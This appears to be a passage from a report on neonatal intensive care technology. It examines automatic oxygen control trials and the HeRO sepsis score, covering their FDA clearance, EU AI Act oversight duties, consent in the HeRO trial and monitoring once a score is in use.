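Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and many premature babies need more. Nurses usually adjust the oxygen concentration by hand. With automatic control, the oximeter sends each reading to software in the ventilator or other breathing device. The software compares the reading with a target range that a doctor has chosen and calculates a new oxygen concentration, which the device delivers. The oximeter then measures how the baby's SpO2 has changed, and the cycle repeats.

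Nair, Loganathan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Oxygen Delivery in Neonatal Intensive Care*, describe three ways to calculate the change. Some devices apply fixed rules based on how far the SpO2 is from the target and how quickly it is moving. Others estimate how strongly a particular baby responds to oxygen. The third kind uses a standard method from engineering, which in its basic form adds three corrections to a baseline:

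oxygen = baseline + a × shortfall + b × accumulated shortfall + c × speed at which the shortfall is growing

Suppose a baby usually needs 30% oxygen and the target is an SpO2 of 93%. The reading has dropped to 87% and is still falling by 0.2 points a second, and the shortfalls in each second so far add up to 120. With invented weights of 1, 0.02 and 10, the device would deliver:

30 + 6 + 2.4 + 2 = 40.4%

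Later the reading is back at 93% and rising by 0.2 points a second, and the accumulated shortfall has reached 200. The device would now deliver:

30 + 0 + 4 − 2 = 32%

The last correction has turned negative, so the device is already reducing the oxygen before the baby has too much. A nurse who turned up the oxygen by hand would have to come back to turn it down, and in Leiden the baby's SpO2 often overshot before then.

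Two devices with the same target range can treat a baby differently. Nair and colleagues describe a comparison in which 15 premature babies spent 24 hours on each of two systems. The first kept them in range 80% of the time and the second 69%. The first allowed less time above the range (6% compared with 16%) but more time below it (15% compared with 9%). A hospital that buys one of these devices is therefore choosing, perhaps without knowing it, whether babies will spend more time above the range or below it.

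### Too much oxygen and too little

The choice of oxygen target matters because too little and too much oxygen both harm babies. Vermont Oxford Network's *Evidence to Practice* (2025) presents the pooled results of five randomised trials that compared a low SpO2 target (85% to 89%) with a high one (91% to 95%) in 4,965 extremely premature babies.

| Outcome with the low target | Relative risk | Change per 1,000 babies |
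|---|---|---|
| Death by 18 to 24 months | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.31) | 28 more |
| Necrotizing enterocolitis | 1.24 (1.05 to 1.47) | About 20 more |
| Severe retinopathy of prematurity | 0.72 (0.61 to 0.85) | About 40 fewer |
| Major disability | 1.01 (0.93 to 1.09) | No clear change |

Most units now aim close to the high target, because death is worse than an eye disease that doctors can often treat. But a baby with a target of 90% to 95% can still spend hours above or below that range, and automatic control is meant to shorten that time.

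### Better control without better outcomes

Automatic control usually keeps babies in their target oxygen range for longer than manual control does. The table shows four of the randomised trials reviewed in *Closed-Loop Automated Oxygen Control in Preterm Infants Receiving Non-Invasive Respiratory Support* (Kaltsogianni, Dassios and Greenough, 2025). In the first two, each baby spent a day on each method.

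| Babies | Period studied | In range, automatic | In range, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 born before 33 weeks, target 91–95% or 89–93% | 24 hours on each | 62% for both targets | 58% and 54% |
| 34 born before 37 weeks | 24 hours on each | 71% | 61% |
| 60 on high-flow oxygen through the nose | Whole course of that treatment | 81% | 55% |
| 23 born before 28 weeks | 28 days | 69% | 48% |

The gain varies a lot, and not every trial found one. In a trial of 44 babies, time in range didn't differ significantly, though babies on automatic control spent less time with an SpO2 below 80% (0.1% compared with 0.6%). In the 28-day trial, automatic control increased the time spent below the range in the first days of life. *Closed‐loop automated oxygen control in late preterm and term, ventilated infants* (Kaltsogianni, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found that time in range also rose among 40 more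 mature babies.

Nurses also make fewer adjustments. According to *Reducing Brain Injury of Preterm Infants in the Delivery Room*, the median number of manual changes in 24 hours fell from 77 to 52 in the trial of 34 babies, which is still about one every 28 minutes.

Until recently, no one knew whether automatic oxygen control makes babies healthier, because most trials lasted a day or less. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) report the first large test, the FiO2-C trial, in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*. They randomly assigned 1,082 babies born at 23 to 27 weeks, in 32 units in China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, to automatic control or routine manual control. Staff could still adjust the oxygen by hand in both groups.

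| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the outcomes below (main outcome) | 206 of 534 (39%) | 222 of 538 (41%) |
| Death | 48 of 536 (9%) | 50 of 541 (9%) |
| Necrotizing enterocolitis | 27 of 538 (5%) | 36 of 542 (7%) |
| Chronic lung disease | 104 of 486 (21%) | 110 of 485 (23%) |
| Severe retinopathy of prematurity | 86 of 491 (18%) | 95 of 496 (19%) |

Automatic control did not improve the main outcome (odds ratio 0.90, interval 0.65 to 1.24; P = 0.47). The results in every row slightly favour it, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

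The trial doesn't rule out a useful benefit. It was planned for 2,340 babies, according to Nair and colleagues, but the researchers stopped at less than half that number because recruitment was slow. If 41% of babies on manual control have a bad outcome, the interval allows for a rate of about 31% to 47% on automatic control.

There was also little reason to expect more than a modest benefit. In the pooled trials of oxygen targets, researchers compared saturation targets about six points apart, and the rate of severe eye disease differed by only four percentage points. Automatic control mainly reduces the time spent outside a single target range, which is probably a smaller change. Kaltsogianni and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 69 ventilated babies in which automatic control shortened ventilation and reduced chronic lung disease. That result looks too optimistic given the much larger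 FiO2-C trial, at least for the most premature babies.

Franz and colleagues conclude that hospitals can consider long-term automatic oxygen control a safe way to reduce workload. They also report four serious incidents involving the software, none with apparent harm, and recommend testing each algorithm before routine use.

### What staff still have to notice

A doctor still has to choose the target range, and if that range is unsuitable, the device will hold the baby in it just as reliably. *Routine use of automated FiO2 control in Poland* (Wilinska, Bachman and colleagues, 2023) covers 593 cases from five units, and staff changed the range during treatment in only 7% of them.

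Switching to automatic control may also lower babies' average SpO2 unintentionally if a unit keeps its old target range. Nair and colleagues point out that nurses tend to keep babies near the top of a 90% to 95% range, while the devices target the middle.

Staff also have to notice when the sensor's reading is wrong. If a sensor slips off a baby's foot and reads 82%, the device will raise the oxygen. The baby's true SpO2 rises, but the reading stays at 82%, so the device raises the oxygen again. A nurse would probably see that the baby was pink and check the sensor. Nair and colleagues describe a survey of British units in which two units reported that babies had received too much oxygen in this way. An oximeter that reads too high, as some do on darker skin, causes the device to give too little oxygen and sets off no alarm.

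A deterioration is hardest to notice when the device is compensating for it. Suppose a baby's SpO2 stays at 92% all night, while the oxygen needed to keep it there rises from 28% at midnight to 34% at 3 a.m. and 45% at 6 a.m. The baby may have sepsis or a collapsing lung, but no low-oxygen alarm has sounded. With manual control, the nurse would have turned up the oxygen several times and would know that something had changed.

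Extra oxygen can also hide pauses in breathing, which may call for stimulating the baby or helping it breathe. Smoother SpO2 readings could affect POWS too, though probably only slightly.

The simplest remedy is to watch the oxygen concentration as well as the SpO2. In Nair and colleagues' unit, staff alert a doctor if the baseline oxygen rises by more than 5%. In the example, that would have happened by 3 a.m. *Advances in respiratory support for high risk newborn infants* suggests building alarms that combine the two measurements.

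### Do fewer adjustments free attention or reduce awareness?

Both effects are plausible. A nurse who no longer has to adjust one baby's oxygen every 20 minutes has more time to examine that baby or care for another. But each adjustment was also a reason to look at the baby, and a nurse who makes only two a day could easily lose track of how much oxygen the baby needs.

In Wilinska and colleagues' survey, senior staff at all five Polish units said that automatic oxygen control reduced workload and the risk from nurses being distracted. Respondents at four of the units also said that staff relied on it too much and ignored alarms, and those at two thought it had masked a deterioration. These are impressions from units that had chosen to use the technology, so the survey shows that users have these concerns but not how often the problems lead to harm.

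Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska (2019), in *Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control*, tried to measure the risk in a Warsaw unit. They argue that automatic control changes what a low-oxygen alarm means. Under manual control, the alarm prompts the nurse to consider giving more oxygen. An automatic device has already given more by the time the alarm sounds, so something else may be wrong. The researchers therefore tested whether staff could manage with fewer alarms.

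Twenty-one babies alternated daily between tight alarm settings with a 30-second delay and limits about two points wider with a 90-second delay. The looser settings cut SpO2 alarms from 5.2 an hour to 1.6. Nurses adjusted the oxygen by hand about twice a day with either setting. Babies spent about 0.2% to 0.3% of the time with an SpO2 below 80%, with no significant difference between the settings. Of the 14 episodes of very high SpO2 lasting at least three minutes, 11 occurred with the looser settings, but 14 episodes are too few to draw a conclusion.

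Warakomska and colleagues used time at very high or low SpO2 to judge whether staff were relying too much on the device. That measure can't detect the most worrying kind of over-reliance, because SpO2 stays normal when automatic control masks a deterioration. The baby would count as well controlled even if nobody had noticed that the device was supplying more oxygen. Most of the babies were also on ventilators in their first week, when the researchers think they were relatively stable.

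The best evidence against serious harm comes from the FiO2-C trial. If automatic control often delayed the recognition of sepsis or bowel disease, we would expect more babies in that group to die, or to die later in their illness. Deaths were almost equal, at about 50 in each group, and the ages at death and main causes were similar. With so few deaths, though, the true death rate with automatic control could be anywhere from a third lower to 40% higher than without it. Staff in the trial may also have watched the babies more closely than they would in ordinary use.

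None of these studies measured how often nurses looked at a baby or how quickly they noticed that one was getting worse. A hospital whose ventilators store the oxygen concentration could use its own records to measure how quickly staff noticed. It could find each sustained rise in the oxygen given to a baby, check how long passed before somebody examined the baby, and compare those times under manual and automatic control.

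## Approval, consent and checks after installation

American hospitals can buy HeRO because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared it to measure heart rate patterns. A hospital that wants to use it to detect sepsis needs evidence from other sources that it works for that purpose.

### What the FDA cleared

The manufacturer used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The first clearance came in May 2003, a year before the HeRO trial began. Innolitics' *K021230 · Medical Decision Networks · DPS · May 9, 2003 · Cardiovascular* reproduces the record. The company compared HeRO with a GE Marquette workstation that analysed heart rate variability. It submitted technical tests but no clinical data.

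Under that clearance, HeRO reports measurements that identify reduced variability and brief dips in heart rate. It is not meant to provide "any interpretation of those measurements or any kind of diagnosis".

The FDA cleared new versions in 2008, 2011 and 2018, comparing each with the previous one, and the cleared purpose stayed the same. By 2018 the trial had been published for more than six years, and the company cited it in new instructions for users, among articles "supporting the intended use". The FDA still hadn't approved the measurements for any specific diagnosis, though the company may never have asked it to.

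The 2011 version could show the score on the baby's bedside monitor. In the record reproduced by Innolitics, the company argued that this and the other changes raised no new types of safety or effectiveness questions, because the calculation was the same. That is reasonable for a measuring instrument, but staff in Virginia at first ignored the score partly because of where the screen was. Showing the score at the bedside could therefore change how often staff see it and what they do about it.

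### What the manufacturer and hospitals claim

In the trial, Moorman and colleagues taught staff to read the score as a multiple of the average risk of sepsis. Later descriptions make stronger claims. *Decrease mortality through our HeRO early warning system*, the manufacturer's text in a trade directory, promotes HeRO as a system "that tells you what is going to happen". It states that the score rose an average of at least 18 hours before diagnosis and suggests that starting antibiotics that much earlier could stop an infection from spreading, but the trial couldn't measure whether treatment started sooner. UVA Health, the inventors' hospital, also describes HeRO as predicting sepsis.

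These claims are much broader than the cleared purpose. US doctors may generally use a cleared device for other purposes, but the manufacturer's labelling must be truthful and not misleading. The clearance documents don't establish whether the advertising is legal.

Bhowmik (2026), in *How AI Supports Early Sepsis Detection in ICU and NICU Patients*, reports that in April 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool cleared to predict sepsis. HeRO's narrow wording therefore doesn't reflect a general refusal by the FDA to consider claims to predict sepsis.

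### Which software the FDA regulates

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or single test results.
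- It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, but its examples leave little doubt that most sepsis scores are devices. The FDA counts five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, which makes the HRC index a device. Software that uses hourly heart rate and oximeter readings to warn of deterioration is also a device, so POWS would be too. A model that uses only medical records is still a device if it sounds an alarm for sepsis, because staff have to act quickly. The FDA reasons that people rely too much on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information.

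The Kaiser calculator is harder to classify. Staff enter ordinary facts and can look up the formula, which favours an exemption. But the calculator is used to guide care for a life-threatening infection within hours of birth, and the FDA treats software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a device even when it uses ordinary facts.

Regulating an algorithm as a medical device doesn't guarantee clinical evidence. HeRO was regulated as a device from the start, yet the company obtained its first clearance without any patient data.

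### European duties on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for medical AI that doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing says these products must also meet the EU's separate rules for medical devices.

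Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance, and disregard their output or stop them. Article 26 will require hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. NICU staff can already disregard a score, so the hospital's duty may matter more in practice than the developer's.

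Many older systems will be exempt, because a company that sold even one unit of a model in the EU before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Hicks and Fairchild report that HeRO gained European approval in 2012, so it could stay exempt for years, if its fixed formula counts as AI under the Act. Older systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

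Hospitals that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The 2026 amendment weakened this duty, which previously required hospitals to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Consent in the HeRO trial

Moorman and colleagues enrolled the first 186 babies in Virginia, about 6% of the trial, without asking their parents for consent. The university's ethics board hadn't required it. A review group at the NIH then asked the researchers to seek consent, and they began doing so. Their report doesn't give either body's reasons.

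US research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent when a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. The HeRO trial had a fair case for a waiver. The babies were already wearing the sensors, and those whose scores were hidden got the care they would have had anyway. Doctors who saw a score were free to ignore it.

Asking parents also has drawbacks. A mother may be seriously ill after the birth, or still in another hospital, and a baby can become ill or die before anyone reaches her. Babies entered the trial at an average age of 3.8 days, presumably in part because getting consent took time. Parents who are easy to reach may also differ from the others, which would make the results less representative.

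The argument for asking parents for consent is that a displayed score can help a baby only by changing what staff do, which may include taking more blood. The researchers ran the trial because they expected such changes to matter. A parent could reasonably want to know that the hospital was calculating a score and hiding it from their baby's doctors. Nobody knew at the start which group would do better, but the death rate was lower when scores were displayed, which confirmed that the display could matter.

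The NIH group's request looks right for a trial in which death was an outcome. The trial remained feasible with consent, since the researchers enrolled about 2,800 more babies and excluded only three because parents withdrew. For a smaller change, such as a comparison of two screen layouts, telling all parents and letting them opt out would probably be enough.

### What parents hear in routine use

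Hospitals usually treat a monitor as part of ordinary care and don't ask for separate permission to use it, so parents depend on staff or the hospital's publicity for information about it. UC San Diego's *New Technology is Life-Saving Voice for Premature or Critically Ill Infants* tells the public that a HeRO score above 2 is considered an alert for possible infection, and that the hospital expects the technology to cut deaths in the unit by 20%.

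A parent who read that and then saw a score of 3 might think their baby probably had an infection, when the risk of proven sepsis in the next day would be less than 2%. The 20% figure is close to the trial's result, but the trial covered only babies of very low birth weight, and a NICU also treats many heavier babies.

Staff could give parents a more useful explanation in a few sentences. They could say that of 100 babies with a score of 4, two or three will have proven sepsis within a day, and that a high score may lead to an examination or a blood test. They could add that a low score doesn't rule out infection, so parents should still speak up if their baby seems different.

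### What to check once the score is running

A hospital should first count the hours when the score is missing. Gaps are unlikely to be random, because electrodes come off during procedures and sick babies have more procedures. Suppose the score is missing for 5% of all hours but for 20% of hours in the day before a sepsis diagnosis. Any accuracy figure calculated from the remaining hours would leave out many of the most important ones. The FDA recommends that software intended to qualify for an exemption notify users of missing or corrupted data, and a sepsis score should do the same. The screen should also show that the score is missing instead of leaving an old number in place.

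Changes in equipment can alter the score even when the babies' condition hasn't changed. If the unit's average HRC index rises from 1.0 to 1.3 in the week it installs new monitors, the monitors are the most likely cause. The people responsible for the score also need to be told about changes made for other reasons, such as a new oximeter averaging time chosen to reduce alarms, which could affect POWS.

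The hospital needs to check calibration separately by postmenstrual age, because the scores seem less accurate in more mature babies. For each age group, it adds up the predicted daily risks and compares the total with the number of cases. In this invented example, a unit has collected 10,000 patient days, which a full 20-bed unit would collect in about 16 months.

| Postmenstrual age | Patient days | Cases predicted | Cases observed |
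|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32 weeks | 4,000 | 30 | 24 |
| 32 to 35 weeks | 3,000 | 12 | 11 |
| 36 weeks or more | 3,000 | 6 | 13 |
| All babies | 10,000 | 48 | 48 |

The score's overall prediction was exactly right, but the oldest babies had more than twice as many cases as it predicted. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

Reviewing every missed case is manageable. A unit with 20 very low birth weight babies would have about 45 cases of proven sepsis a year at the trial's average risk. If 63% of them had no score of 2 or more in the previous two days, as at Vanderbilt, staff would have two or three missed cases to review each month.

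Antibiotic use is harder to judge because it varied so much between babies in the trial. A hospital would need data on nearly 12,000 babies before installation and as many afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5% increase. A single unit can therefore hope to notice only a large change. It may learn more by checking how often doctors stop antibiotics once a culture comes back negative.

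### When treatment makes a good score look wrong

A score that leads to successful treatment can appear to lose accuracy, because it changes the outcomes it predicts. In the HeRO trial, the death rate after proven sepsis was 38% lower when scores were displayed. If the display caused the whole difference, a model that perfectly predicted these deaths among infants whose scores were hidden would overestimate them by about 60% among infants whose scores were displayed.

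If a hospital corrected the model using the new data, the model would predict fewer deaths. Staff might then respond less urgently, and deaths could rise again.

The effect is probably smaller for a score that predicts positive blood cultures, because doctors usually take the culture before giving antibiotics. In the trial, displaying the score made little difference to the rate of proven sepsis. A bias in the other direction is also possible. If staff take more cultures from babies with high scores, they will find more infections in those babies and miss some in the others, which makes the score look better than it is.

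The safest data for correcting a score come from a period when staff couldn't see it, but these data go out of date as the babies and their care change. Hiding the score again for randomly chosen babies would provide new data. It would also raise the same questions about consent as the original trial, and they would be more serious now that there is evidence that the display saves lives.

### Incidents and responsibility

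Recalls and official incident reports are probably a poor guide to how often sepsis scores fail. The FDA requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as certain malfunctions. But HeRO isn't cleared to detect sepsis, so a low score in a baby who dies of sepsis may not look like a malfunction to anyone, because the monitor measured the heart rate as designed. A hospital could have many such cases without any of them appearing in a public database.

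Failures of automatic oxygen control are easier to recognise but can have several causes. In the British incidents that Nair and colleagues describe, babies received too much oxygen after a sensor gave a false low reading. The control software worked as designed. An investigator would need to ask why the sensor slipped, why the device could keep adding oxygen without a second check, and how many other babies the nurse was looking after.

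Responsibility for a missed infection could be even less clear. The cleared purpose leaves all interpretation to clinicians, so the manufacturer could argue that a doctor shouldn't have been reassured by a low score. The doctor could reply that the hospital had presented the score as a warning of infection and trained staff to report it on every round. A hospital can settle part of this in advance by naming who reviews missed cases, who approves equipment changes and who has the authority to switch the score off.
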